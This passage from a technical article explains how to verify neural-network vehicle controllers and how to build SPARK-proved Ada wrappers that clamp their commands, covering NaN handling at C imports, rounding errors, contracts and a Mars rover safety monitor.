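The crudest method, used in the calculation above, follows the range of possible numbers through the layers, but it loses too much information. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one output from the other. The ranges alone allow any result from −2 to 2, although the true result is always 0. The leading verifiers instead bound each neuron by linear functions of the network's inputs, so that equal terms can cancel. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU neuron's sum is negative and its output is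 0, and one where the sum is positive and passes through unchanged. Each case is easier, but n splits can produce 2ⁿ cases.

These methods now work well on many networks. At the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organised, the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

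One set of tasks covers 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original researchers needed from seconds to days per task, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 tasks within a limit of about two minutes each. Alpha-beta-CROWN also settled all 18 tasks for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each of those tasks covers only small changes to a single image. It settled 38 of 60 tasks in a deliberately difficult set of image tasks.

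Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong results. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers would like to eventually require a proof with every claim that a property holds, so that an independent program can check the claim.

Verifying a property of a network's individual outputs does not show that a vehicle stays safe over many steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) addresses this with a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a rule that specifies which accelerations are permitted in each situation, and an existing proof that any controller that follows the rule is safe for an unlimited time. Such proofs combine the steps of a program with the equations of motion. For a car following another car, the rule always permits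 full braking and permits other accelerations only when speed and distance meet certain conditions.

VerSAILLE turns the rule into a formula that relates the car's situation to the acceleration the network chooses. A verifier then tries to prove that the network satisfies this formula in every situation the safety proof covers. If it succeeds, the safety guarantee carries over to the network without anyone having to trace the car's motion step by step. The formula usually contains squares or products, such as the square of the speed in a stopping distance, but the verifiers the team used accepted only linear conditions. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, therefore divides the inputs into regions and replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations. It then checks any apparent counterexample against the original conditions.

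For the car-following example, the method took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a network safe or list all its counterexamples. The team also examined eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Only two of the eight are safe when the other aircraft flies level. In one counterexample, the network's advice switches from climb to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Another network steered an airship through wind. It performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input range because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

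The main limitation is size. The largest network the team verified had 270 neurons. Verifiers can handle far larger networks when a property concerns a tiny region of the inputs, such as small changes to one image, but a safety proof has to cover every situation the vehicle can get into.

### Real-number proofs and rounded arithmetic

The 2026 competition included 50 new tasks about adaptive cruise control. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 of the properties, and two other verifiers each reported counterexamples to 17. The organisers penalised none of the three, even though 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, so at least one property counted as both proved and violated.

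The rules allow this because many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the organisers check each counterexample by running the network in floating point. If the computed output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but does not overturn another verifier's proof. The disputed property is probably such a case. Ladner and colleagues note that even the order of the additions can change the result slightly. A SPARK version of the network may add the products in a different order from the version the verifier analysed, so the proof does not automatically apply to it.

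Small errors like these can make a safe controller unsafe. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that moves towards a wall and repeatedly chooses its speed. It may choose any speed that does not take it past the wall before its next decision. This rule is safe over the real numbers. But when the robot is at the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. The robot needs to be able to reverse, because even if it slows down earlier, further errors can still carry it past the wall.

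The cruise-control rule from the VerSAILLE work had a similar flaw, because it relied on braking at exactly the maximum rate. If the example vehicle brakes at 3.9 m/s² instead of 4, its stopping distance grows from 12.5 m to 12.8 m. A rule that leaves exactly 12.5 m leaves too little room if a rounding error or a slightly weak actuator reduces the braking by that much.

Teuber and colleagues revised the rule to tolerate a bounded error, then verified the network again, allowing for that error in every output. The cruise-control network has 256 neurons, and its verification took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. Finally, a tool called Daisy generated code for the network that uses fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as integers with an implied binary point. Daisy guarantees that the code's rounding errors stay within the bound. The same steps worked for the two aircraft networks that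 VerSAILLE had proved safe.

This closes the gap for small networks, but Daisy generates C++, not SPARK. An engineer who wrote the network in SPARK would have to bound its rounding error separately. Dross and Kanig did this for their weighted average by comparing the program with an exact calculation on rational numbers. They proved that rounding can push the average at most 3.5 beyond the limit of 167,772. The proof took almost 400 lines of verification-only code for a 25-line program.

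Depth makes the problem worse. In the clamped network above, rounding in the first layer can change an output by about 0.0006. The second layer can magnify this error 200 times, to about 0.12. After the third layer the error bound exceeds 24, which is useless because the outputs can only range from −1 to 1. Clamping prevents overflow but does not make the results accurate. A useful bound would have to use the actual weights, as Daisy does.

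### When to leave the network outside

The best candidate for SPARK is a network with a few hundred neurons and a handful of sensor inputs that has to run in the same program as the wrapper. An exception or a stray memory write in the network's code could then disable the wrapper too. Proving that code free of run-time errors removes this danger.

Larger networks are usually better left outside SPARK. A network that interprets camera images may have millions of weights and run on a graphics processor, using libraries written in other languages. Rewriting all of this in SPARK would take a lot of work, and its main benefit would be excluding faults such as NaN, which a wrapper can catch with a simple check on the output. Engineers can still use a verifier to prove properties of a network outside SPARK, because verifiers work on the trained network, not on SPARK code. Teuber and colleagues likewise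 see guarding a controller from outside as an option when the network cannot be verified directly.

A network outside SPARK needs its own process, or preferably its own processor, so that a crash or memory fault cannot spread to the wrapper. In the example vehicle, the network is supposed to send the wrapper one number every 0.1 seconds, but that number may be late, missing or invalid.

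## Reading the controller's output safely

In the example vehicle, the network runs on a graphics processor, and a function written in C fetches its latest output. The wrapper can call this function once a developer has written an Ada declaration for it:

```ada
function Read_Request return Float with
  Import, Convention => C, External_Name => "read_request";
```

GNATprove cannot analyse C. When SPARK code calls a C function, GNATprove relies on the function's contract, as it does for any other call, but nobody has proved that the C body fulfils that contract.

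### What the declaration asserts

`Read_Request` has no postcondition, yet GNATprove assumes a good deal about it. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* lists what a subprogram must satisfy if SPARK code calls it and GNATprove does not analyse its body. These are the main items, each with a way it could fail in the vehicle:

| What GNATprove assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Results and outputs are valid values of their types | The network outputs NaN |
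| Every stated postcondition holds | The postcondition limits the result to ±10, but a retrained network outputs 50 |
| The code touches no global data beyond what the declaration lists | The C function changes a variable that the wrapper also uses |
| The code sets every `out` parameter completely and leaves `in` parameters alone | The C function returns early after an error and leaves its output unset |
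| The code creates no aliases | It returns a pointer to memory that the wrapper already uses |
| The code raises only the exceptions listed | A C++ exception propagates into the wrapper |
| A function without side effects always returns | The call waits for a graphics processor that has hung |

Foreign code that hangs or corrupts memory needs a remedy outside the wrapper's source code. Some of the other assumptions depend on how the developer writes the declaration.

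One trap is to leave out the global data. GNATprove then assumes that there is none, so `Read_Request` looks like a mathematical function without inputs, which must return the same number at every call. GNATprove could "prove" that the request never changes. To prevent this, the developer can declare the network's output as external data that may change at any time, and mark the function as one that reads such data. (The code below omits these details.)

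Choosing too narrow a result type is a worse mistake. Suppose the developer declares a subtype `Command` with the range −4.0 to 2.0 and makes `Read_Request` return a `Command`. GNATprove then assumes that the network's output is within that range, and it would prove Claim 2 even for a wrapper that passed every request straight to the motor. Run-time checks would not help either. The compiler source code published by GNU shows that GNAT omits a range check when the source subtype lies within the target range, so a request of +50 m/s² would reach the motor even with all the default checks switched on. Imported data should therefore have a wide type, and the wrapper should narrow it with explicit tests.

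Some companies have a procedure for ensuring that these assumptions hold. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* matches each assumption to a step in the company's process for developing SPARK software. Reviewers check Ada code outside SPARK, and according to NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, such code must normally keep its run-time checks. For code in other languages, such as a network in C++, NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* makes compliance with the contracts a condition for using the process, so evidence of compliance has to come from elsewhere.

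### A proved clamp that returns NaN

Here is a natural body for the `Limit_Command` function:

```ada
function Limit_Command (Request : Float) return Float with
  Post => Limit_Command'Result in -4.0 .. 2.0
is
begin
   if Request > 2.0 then
      return 2.0;
   elsif Request < -4.0 then
      return -4.0;
   else
      return Request;
   end if;
end Limit_Command;
```

GNATprove should be able to prove this easily. The first two branches return the limits themselves. The third runs only if the request is neither above 2 nor below −4, so the request is already within the limits.

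That last step is wrong for NaN. Under the floating-point standard, both `NaN > 2.0` and `NaN < -4.0` are false, so the function returns NaN, which is not between −4 and 2. The proof doesn't cover this case because GNATprove treats NaN and the infinities as invalid and assumes that every `Float` parameter is valid. Proved SPARK code never produces such a value, but the C function can return one.

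Infinity is harmless here, although SPARK excludes it too. Positive infinity is greater than 2, so the clamp returns 2, and it returns −4 for negative infinity.

A single 0/0 inside the network can produce a NaN at its output, because most arithmetic on NaN gives NaN. The wrapper's arithmetic can spread it further. If the wrapper smooths its commands by averaging each new request with the previous command, a single NaN request turns every later command into NaN.

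### What the running program does

Whether a run-time check catches the NaN depends on the declared result type and the compiler settings. With GNAT, the clamp behaves as follows:

| Build | Result type `Float` | Result type with range −4.0 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Default checks | Returns NaN | Exception |
| Default checks, and postconditions executed (`-gnata`) | Exception | Exception |
| All validity checks on (`-gnatVa`) | Exception | Exception |
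| Checks suppressed (`-gnatp`), postconditions not executed | Returns NaN | Returns NaN |

The default checks do not catch a NaN in a plain `Float`. When a GNAT user ran into this in 2002, Robert Dewar, one of the compiler's main developers, replied that a NaN fails every range check, but that the user's program had no range checks because all its floating-point types were unconstrained (Dewar (2002), in *How to catch NaNs with gnat3.14p*).

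For a type with a range, GNAT inserts a test that raises an exception if the value is *not in* the range. This catches NaN, because NaN is not in any range. A test for "above 2 or below −4" would miss it, as the clamp does.

GNAT can also insert its own validity checks. By default it does so only in the few places where an invalid value could cause a wild jump or overwrite memory, such as array indices. According to the GCC documentation, floating-point values are not checked unless the developer adds the switch `-gnatVf`, along with others that select where to check. The documentation advises against the extra checks in production builds because they often add a lot of overhead and can interfere with optimisation.

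The bottom row of the table matters most for a proved wrapper. GNATprove proves that the clamp's range check cannot fail, so a project that suppresses proved checks would remove the only check that would stop the NaN. Keeping the check is better, but then a NaN from the network raises an exception that stops the wrapper just when it must brake the vehicle.

The table describes GNAT's behavior, but the Ada language guarantees less. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Annotated Ada Reference Manual (Ada 202y Draft 1)* allows a program to store an invalid number from an imported function or test whether it is valid. Almost any other use makes the execution "erroneous", meaning the language no longer defines what happens.

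### Why a validity test adds nothing to the proof

Ada has a test for this situation. The attribute `'Valid` is true if a variable holds a legal value of its type, and the Ada Rapporteur Group's *Ada Reference Manual (Ada 2022)* names data from foreign languages among its uses. The wrapper could apply it before the clamp:

```ada
Request := Read_Request;
if Request'Valid then
   Command := Limit_Command (Request);
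else
   Command := -4.0;
end if;
```

This works at run time, because a NaN fails the test and the vehicle brakes. But by default GNATprove assumes that `'Valid` is always true, and warns that it is doing so. Every proof would therefore still succeed if a later edit deleted the test.

The assumption also makes GNATprove treat the `else` branch as unreachable, and anything can be proved about code that never runs. If the developer had typed `40.0` there instead of `-4.0`, GNATprove would still prove that the command is at most 2. It would also miss a division by zero in the branch. The proof would therefore cover all of the wrapper except the code that handles a failed network.

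The same thing happens in a small AdaCore example that reinterprets the bits of an integer as a `Float`. GNATprove reports that the conversion could produce NaN, then proves the assertion on the next line that the result is valid. A developer who sees only the proved assertion would be misled. For an imported function, GNATprove doesn't give even that message about the conversion.

### Marking data as potentially invalid

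SPARK 26 removed this limitation with an aspect (an annotation on a declaration) called `Potentially_Invalid`, which AdaCore's *SPARK 26 Release Notes* announced. With it, the code becomes:

```ada
function Read_Request return Float with
  Import, Convention => C, External_Name => "read_request",
  Potentially_Invalid => Read_Request'Result;

procedure Get_Command (Command : out Float) with
  Post => Command in -4.0 .. 2.0
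is
   Request : Float := Read_Request with Potentially_Invalid;
begin
   if Request'Valid then
      Command := Limit_Command (Request);
   else
      Command := -4.0;
   end if;
end Get_Command;
```

GNATprove now allows for `Request'Valid` being either True or False. Without the test, it would report that a validity check might fail at the call to `Limit_Command`. It also analyses the `else` branch, so it would detect that a mistyped `40.0` there violates the postcondition.

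According to AdaCore's *Specification Features*, GNATprove generally adds a validity check wherever the program evaluates a potentially invalid object. Testing `'Valid` does not count as evaluating the object. Copying a whole record or array into another potentially invalid object also triggers no check, so the copy may be invalid too. Copying a single number normally triggers a check, because Ada already treats copying an invalid number as an error. The declaration of `Request` above relies on an exception for imported functions whose result type is exactly the type of the variable.

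AdaCore's *Representation Issues* does not allow the aspect on a parameter that is a single number. If the C program is in charge and calls `Limit_Command` with the request as a parameter, GNATprove assumes that the C program passes a valid `Float`, and the NaN problem returns. GNATprove's `--assumptions` switch, which lists assumptions that still need support, would not reveal this one, because it covers only the subprograms that SPARK code calls and not those that call SPARK code. The wrapper should therefore fetch the request itself or receive it inside a record, which can have the aspect.

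In a variable-length message, the C code may write array bounds or the fields that select a record's layout. These must be valid even in a potentially invalid object, and GNATprove assumes they are without checking them. A message with a fixed layout avoids this problem.

If the network writes its output to a fixed address in shared memory, and the wrapper tests that location with `'Valid` before reading the number, the network could write a NaN between the test and the read. The wrapper should copy the message once, as a record, and then test and use only the copy.

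Postconditions on the imported function can undo the benefit. If the developer adds the postcondition that the result of `Read_Request` is at most 10, GNATprove warns that it assumes the result is valid, because evaluating the postcondition means reading a number that may be invalid. The warning disappears if the postcondition first requires the result to be valid, but then the developer is once again assuming without proof that the network never outputs NaN.

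Some such postconditions are harmful because they can introduce a contradiction, from which the solvers could prove anything. AdaCore gives the example of an imported function whose result type has the range 1 to 127 and whose postcondition states that the result is invalid and equals −1. This conflicts with GNATprove's logic, in which every number of this type lies between 1 and 127. For the wrapper, it is best to give `Read_Request` no postcondition. A team can also use the `-D` switch in SPARK 26 to turn this warning, and the one about `'Valid` always being true, into errors.

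### Sending integers instead

Invalid values exist only because some bit patterns have no meaning as a number of the declared type. Another remedy is to import the request as a type for which every pattern has a meaning. An unsigned 32-bit integer is such a type, so the C function could return the raw bits of its floating-point result. In single precision, the eight exponent bits are all 1 for NaN and the infinities and for nothing else, so the test is simple:

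```ada
function Is_Finite (Bits : Unsigned_32) return Boolean is
  ((Bits and 16#7F80_0000#) /= 16#7F80_0000#);
```

GNATprove flags the conversion of the bits back into a `Float` because some 32-bit patterns are NaN. The check depends on the two types, not the particular value, so calling `Is_Finite` first makes no difference. The developer can justify the message by review, which was reasonable before SPARK 26. In SPARK 26, the developer can instead mark the conversion as potentially invalid and test the result with `'Valid`, which makes `Is_Finite` redundant.

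The wrapper could also avoid the conversion. Non-negative floating-point numbers keep their order when their bits are read as integers. Requests from 0 to 2.0 correspond to the integers from 0 to `16#4000_0000#`, and requests from −0.0 to −4.0 to those from `16#8000_0000#` to `16#C080_0000#`. A wrapper that accepts only these two ranges rejects NaN and both infinities without any floating-point operation. GNATprove can prove that the output bits stay in the two ranges, but a reviewer has to confirm that the ranges represent the right accelerations.

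A cleaner design sends scaled integers, for example the acceleration in thousandths of a metre per second squared as a signed 16-bit number. The limits become −4,000 and 2,000, all 65,536 bit patterns are valid, and the clamp is correct because integers have no NaN. If the rest of the wrapper uses floating point, it can convert the integer and divide by 1,000.

In this design, the C code still has to deal with NaN. In C, converting NaN to an integer has no defined result. On common processors the result is often 0, which the wrapper treats as an ordinary request to coast. The C code must therefore check for NaN, infinity and numbers too large for 16 bits before it converts the output. It can then report a failure by sending a reserved number such as −32,768, and the wrapper can respond by braking.

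Ada's fixed-point types, which store fractions as scaled integers, seem suited to reading this output, with two complications. AdaCore's *GNATprove Limitations* states that GNATprove rejects any conversion between fixed-point and floating-point types, so a wrapper that mixes them has to convert through an integer. The scale can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If the developer specifies only a precision of 0.001, Ada by default chooses a power of two as the scale, here 1/1,024, and a program that reads the C code's −4,000 directly as such a number gets −3.906 instead of −4. To prevent this, the developer has to specify a scale of exactly 0.001. NVIDIA's process avoids floating point in SPARK code, so the company also doesn't have to show that its hardware follows the floating-point standard.

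| Remedy | What GNATprove can establish | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| `Potentially_Invalid` and `'Valid` | No invalid request is used, and the fallback branch is correct | The imported declaration makes no further claims about the result |
| Raw bits | The bit test and everything done with the integer | The meaning of the bit ranges, or the conversion back to `Float` |
| Scaled integers | All arithmetic on the request inside the wrapper | The C code's handling of NaN and overflow, and the scale |

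For a new wrapper on SPARK 26 or later, `Potentially_Invalid` is probably the best default, because it relies least on the C code. AdaCore warns that it takes more effort from both the user and the tool, and recommends it only where necessary. It is necessary in a wrapper that reads one number from a network. Scaled integers are attractive if the processor link or the actuator already uses integers.

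### Valid numbers that are still wrong

A request can be a valid number but out of date. If the network's process freezes, the shared memory may keep its last request, say +1 m/s², indefinitely. The wrapper can detect this if each message carries a counter that the network's program increases by one every time. If the counter has not changed since the previous cycle, the request is stale. Checking for repeated accelerations would not work, because a healthy network may request the same acceleration for minutes on an empty road. An 8-bit counter returns to the same number after 256 messages, or 25.6 seconds, so a wrapper that checks it every 0.1 seconds will not mistake a new message for the previous one.

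The counter does not detect a frozen camera, since the network may keep producing new requests from the same image. To make this detectable, the message must also include the time at which the sensors took their readings. The wrapper subtracts this time from the current time and rejects requests based on data older than, say, 0.2 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 2 m. It should also reject times in the future, because a corrupted time could otherwise produce a negative age, which would pass the test.

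The wrapper must not wait for a message. The C function should immediately return whatever it has, with a flag if nothing is new, and the wrapper should hand over to the baseline controller if it has no fresh request when the command is due. Braking firmly for every late message might make the vehicle jerk, so a designer may prefer to have the wrapper repeat the last command once or twice. At 10 m/s, the vehicle moves a metre closer to the obstacle with each repetition.

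The wrapper can also read a message while the network is still writing it, and combine a new counter with an old request. Every field is valid on its own, but a checksum over the whole message detects nearly all such mixtures. AdaCore also requires such shared data to be declared volatile, so that GNATprove allows for it changing at any time, and synchronised to prevent simultaneous access.

Mis-scaled requests are the hardest to detect. Networks often produce outputs between −1 and 1, and the surrounding program converts them to physical units. Suppose −1 means full braking at −4 m/s², but someone forgets to multiply by 4. The wrapper then receives −1 m/s², a valid, fresh and reasonable request. From 10 m/s, the vehicle would need 50 m to stop instead of 12.5 m.

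Separate Ada types for network outputs and accelerations help inside the wrapper, because the compiler rejects code that uses one as the other without an explicit conversion. The types cannot show which of the two the C code sends, so engineers need to check this with an end-to-end test. They feed recorded sensor data through the network and the C code, and check that a scene that calls for full braking arrives at the wrapper as −4. They need to repeat the test after every retraining, since the scale may change along with the weights. If each message also carries an identifier for the network version and its scale, the wrapper can reject any combination that has not passed the test.

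## Proving a limit on every command

Claim 2 is that every command to the motor and brakes lies between −4 and +2 m/s². The proof uses no fact about the network, so it still holds if the network is retrained or replaced with a random number generator.

### The argument, premise by premise

GNATprove shows that a subprogram's postcondition holds for all inputs that fulfil its precondition, as AdaCore explains. `Limit_Command` has no precondition and accepts any valid `Float`, so the proof covers a request of 10³⁰ as well as a request of 1. Getting from that function to the actuators takes several more premises:

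1. For every valid request, the result of `Limit_Command` lies between −4 and 2. GNATprove proves this from the function's body.
2. The function always returns a result. GNATprove proves this too, by ruling out run-time errors and endless loops.
3. Every request that reaches the function is valid. The wrapper tests for this beforehand, because a NaN would pass through the clamp.
4. The actuators act on the function's result and not on some altered version of it. This usually depends on a driver outside SPARK that turns the number into an electrical signal.
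5. No other path leads to the actuators.
6. Nothing outside the wrapper can change the wrapper's code or memory.

If all six hold, every command is within the limits. The network appears only as the source of a number that could be anything.

For a function this small, testing could replace the first premise. A single-precision input has about 4.3 billion bit patterns, and a computer can try them all in minutes. If the function also takes the previous command as an input, the proof is hardly any harder, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations to test, which would take almost 600 years at a billion tests a second.

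The limit holds for every command only if no command can bypass the wrapper, a premise that is easy to overlook. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 article on what monitoring can achieve, discusses a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To enforce the rule, engineers must identify every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. A vehicle may likewise have a diagnostic routine that can operate the brakes, or a parking assistant on the same data bus as the motor. If the computer running the network is also on that bus, a fault could make it send a command that bypasses the wrapper.

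Within one program, SPARK can help to close such paths. The developer puts the hardware access inside a package that offers a single procedure:

```ada
package Actuators with SPARK_Mode is
   subtype Command is Float range -4.0 .. 2.0;
   procedure Send (Value : Command);
end Actuators;
```

GNATprove then requires proof that the value is in range at every call from SPARK code. Calls from ordinary Ada code get a run-time check instead, unless someone has switched it off. C code can bypass the package by using the hardware address directly, so memory protection and the wiring have to block that access.

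### Writing the limits as contracts

The range alone is a weak contract, because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, ask two things of a monitor. It must be sound, so that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it preserves behaviour that already obeyed the rule. A second condition adds transparency:

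```ada
function Limit_Command (Request : Float) return Float with
  Post => Limit_Command'Result in -4.0 .. 2.0
    and then (if Request in -4.0 .. 2.0
              then Limit_Command'Result = Request);
```

The designer can still choose how the wrapper handles a request of 50. It can clamp the request to 2, which can hide a missing requirement, or it can brake, treating the request as a sign of a broken network.

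A limit on change between cycles prevents jerky driving. Suppose the command may change by at most 0.5 m/s² per cycle:

```ada
function Limit_Change
  (Request : Float; Previous : Command) return Command
with
  Post => Limit_Change'Result in Previous - 0.5 .. Previous + 0.5;
```

The body clamps the request to a range whose lower limit is the larger of −4 and `Previous - 0.5` and whose upper limit is the smaller of 2 and `Previous + 0.5`. The more natural-looking postcondition, `abs (Limit_Change'Result - Previous) <= 0.5`, is false for this body because of rounding. If the previous command was 0.5 + 3 × 2⁻²⁴ and the network's request is 2, `Previous + 0.5` falls exactly halfway between two single-precision numbers and rounds up. The command then rises by about 0.00000006 more than 0.5. The excess is too small for a passenger to notice, but GNATprove would correctly reject the postcondition.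 The developer can use the form above, which rounds in the same way as the code, or allow a change of 0.501.

This contract also relies more heavily than the range limit on there being no other path to the actuators. Suppose two programs, each with a proved change limit, take turns sending commands. One always sends −4 m/s² and the other always sends 2 m/s². Each program satisfies its own contract and the range limit still holds, but the actuators receive a jump of 6 m/s² every time the programs alternate.

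Limiting the change makes braking slower too. From +2, the command needs twelve cycles to reach −4, and a vehicle that starts at 10 m/s travels about 21 m before it stops, instead of 12.5 m. The switch to the baseline controller should therefore be exempt from the change limit. Ada's `Contract_Cases` can express this, with one case for each situation:

```ada
procedure Next_Command
  (Request : Float; Fresh : Boolean; Current : in out Command)
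with
  Contract_Cases =>
    (not Fresh or Request not in -10.0 .. 10.0 =>
       Current = -4.0,
     others =>
       Current in Current'Old - 0.5 .. Current'Old + 0.5);
```

`Current'Old` is the command from the previous cycle. If the request is stale or implausible, the new command must be −4 at once. Otherwise it may differ from the previous command by at most 0.5, and its type keeps it in range. If the developer had applied the change limit in both cases, no command could satisfy the contract when a stale or implausible request followed a command of +2, because the new command would have to be both −4 and at least 1.5. GNATprove would report that it could not prove the postcondition.

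The baseline command is crude, which is acceptable in this kind of design, known as Simplex. Zheng and colleagues stress that the safe controller need not match what the learned one can do and only has to be a simple, verified way to keep or regain safety. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 uses a similar arrangement, and according to *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, the function it keeps within bounds could be a deep neural network.

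### AdaCore's Mars rover

In AdaCore's *Let’s Write a Safety Monitor for a Mars Rover!* (2025), Tony Aiello uses such a contract to add a safety property to the software of a small, physical demonstration rover. GNATprove had already proved all of that software free of run-time errors. The rover has two modes, neither of which uses a learned controller. In one, hand-written code drives the rover forward and looks for a new direction when something is in the way. In the other, a person steers with buttons.

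Aiello wanted to prove that the rover doesn't crash into obstacles, but software cannot prevent an obstacle from rolling into the rover's path or the motors from sticking at full power. The formal property is therefore about what the program knows and what it commands:

```text
last sonar reading < 20  and  wheels set to straight
   implies   left motor power ≤ 0  and  right motor power ≤ 0
```

The program had no way to express this, because the rover's hardware layer could set the wheels and motors but not report their settings. To stand for the missing information, Aiello declared ghost functions such as `Get_Turn`, which exist only for the proof and have no body. Aiello also gave the procedure `Set_Turn` a postcondition that `Get_Turn` equals the new setting after the call. Because `Get_Turn` has no body, GNATprove cannot check this and must assume that the hardware layer behaves this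 way.

The first postcondition for the motors was wrong because it specified only the power of the motor that the program had just set. After the code set the left motor to 0 and then the right one, GNATprove could not prove that the left was still at 0, because the postcondition did not rule out one motor changing when the other was set. The corrected version also requires the other motor to keep its power.

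One failure occurred in the remote-control mode, where the person pressing the buttons has much the same role as an unverified network. In each cycle, the program reads the sonar and ignores the "up" button if the distance is below 20 units. It then works out the command from the buttons and leaves the motor settings unchanged if the command is the same as in the previous cycle.

GNATprove needed a loop invariant to connect one cycle to the next. Aiello's invariant was that the rover drives straight forward only when the current command is "forward". GNATprove proved that each cycle preserves this, but not that it holds in the first cycle. The program started with the previous command set to "none". If nobody pressed a button, the new command was also "none", so the program detected no change and left the motor settings unchanged. A rover that entered this mode while driving at an obstacle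 would have kept going.

In the demonstration this could not happen, because the autonomous mode stops the motors before it hands over. But nobody had documented that the remote-control mode depended on this, and someone who reused the mode in another machine could have caused an accident. Aiello considered adding a precondition that the rover must be stopped, but instead he gave the previous command an initial value that no combination of buttons produces, so the first cycle now always sets the motors. GNATprove proved the property at proof level 1.

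The March 2025 version established the property at the end of each mode and in every cycle of remote control, but not inside the loop that drove the rover forward autonomously. That loop ended when the sonar reading fell below 30. The program contained no information about the rover's speed, so GNATprove could not rule out a drop in the reading from 31 to 19 in one cycle.

Four months later, AdaCore's *Revisiting the Mars Rover Safety Monitor* (2025) closed this gap with a physical assumption. The loop now ends when the distance falls below 40 units, and it waits 40 milliseconds between measurements. Aiello had measured a top speed of 0.012 units per millisecond and used 0.015 for margin, or 0.6 units per cycle. A ghost procedure without a body has the postcondition that the distance shrinks by no more than 0.6 units between readings. Under this assumption, GNATprove proves the property throughout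 the autonomous mode.

The revision also showed how weak the original property was. While the rover turns on the spot, its wheels are not set to straight, so the property holds even when the rover is right in front of a wall. The old program could finish a turn and drive off without measuring whether the way ahead was clear. The new program keeps checking until the sonar reads at least 40 units straight ahead.

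The physical assumption remains unproved. According to Aiello, it depends on measurements being no more than 40 milliseconds apart and on the sonar detecting what is straight ahead. The second condition looks doubtful in the current program, because the sonar's mast swings from side to side while the rover drives. Two successive readings may be taken in different directions, so the measured distance could fall from 100 to 15 although the rover has barely moved. The assumption would then be false, and the proof would not apply.

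### Controllers generated with their contracts

Aiello wrote the rover's contracts by hand, whereas Salty, an open-source tool, generates both the controller and its contracts from the designer's rules. These rules consist of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must meet as long as the assumptions hold. In theory the controller is correct by construction, but a bug in Salty could still make it faulty. In *End-to-End Verification of Initial and Transition Properties*, Humphrey, Hamil and Huguet therefore extended Salty to output SPARK code that GNATprove can check against the original rules.

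Their simplest example is a traffic light. Its rules are that the light starts red, shows one colour at a time, and moves from red to green to yellow and back to red whenever the input `tick` is true. Salty turns these rules into two contract cases, one for the initial step and one that relates each new colour to the previous one through `'Old`, much as `Next_Command` does. GNATprove proves both. Another rule requires the light to turn green again and again, forever. The team did not try to prove this rule in SPARK, because it concerns more than the next step.

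The team tried 40 sets of rules. Seven produced controllers with more than 4,000 transitions between states, and the analysis ran out of memory. Of the other 33, two also failed with errors, two yielded only partial proofs, and 29 yielded complete proofs of the start and step rules.

SPARK also exposed a mistake in the rules for a team of drones that escorts a "VIP" drone and keeps it away from an enemy. The generated controller had 97 states, and in 34 of them it had no next move. An earlier Python version had run in simulation without anyone noticing the problem. The SPARK version did not compile, because Ada does not allow an empty branch in a case statement. The rules included an assumption that the enemy never enters two of the regions, but as worded, the enemy could enter one and not break the assumption until the next step, when the controller had no next move.

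Salty's guarantees depend on the precondition that the environment behaves as assumed. Salty keeps the functions that test this assumption available at run time, so a program can detect a violation and switch to another routine. A wrapper around a network should not have a similar precondition on the network's requests, because GNATprove cannot check that C code satisfies it.

### The missing example

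Neither the rover nor Salty involves a learned controller. As of December 2026, five web searches and two searches of a preprint archive had found no published SPARK-proved wrapper around one. The searches did not cover Ada-Europe conference proceedings or code on GitHub, so an example may exist there.

The closest match is a later version of the same rover, simulated in AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026). It follows a list of waypoints using pure pursuit, a simple steering rule that turns the wheels in proportion to the error in heading. If the sonar detects an obstacle within the safety distance, the program cuts the motor power regardless of what the steering rule commands. A neural network could replace pure pursuit without any change to this override. Aiello used GNATprove to rule out run-time errors in the navigation code, apart from a few deliberate checks. He advises against using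 SPARK to prove how a controlled machine behaves over time, which he considers a job for other mathematical tools.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a car with a neural controller avoids collisions on a highway for an unlimited time, but they use a theorem prover for physical motion rather than SPARK. NVIDIA uses Ada and SPARK for some of the most critical parts of its operating system for autonomous vehicles, according to Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA*. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company also pairs a learned driving model with independent safety checks. These facts do not establish that the safety checks are written in SPARK.

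The lack of examples is weak evidence that nobody has built a proved clamp, because one is probably too simple to merit a paper and companies rarely publish their control software. But without examples, there is no public record of how such a wrapper performs in service.

### Which requirements a wrapper can enforce

Some requirements are out of reach for any wrapper, however well someone proves it. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Write σ for a run, which may go on forever, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. A set Γ of acceptable runs is a *safety property* if

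```text
σ not in Γ   implies   for some i, no continuation of σ[..i] is in Γ
```

Schneider proved that monitors that work by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, because a monitor can act only on violations that show in the history so far. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The monitor could instead let the program substitute another step, but this would not make any more properties enforceable.

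For the vehicle, this gives the following picture:

| Requirement | When does a violation show? | Can a wrapper enforce it? |
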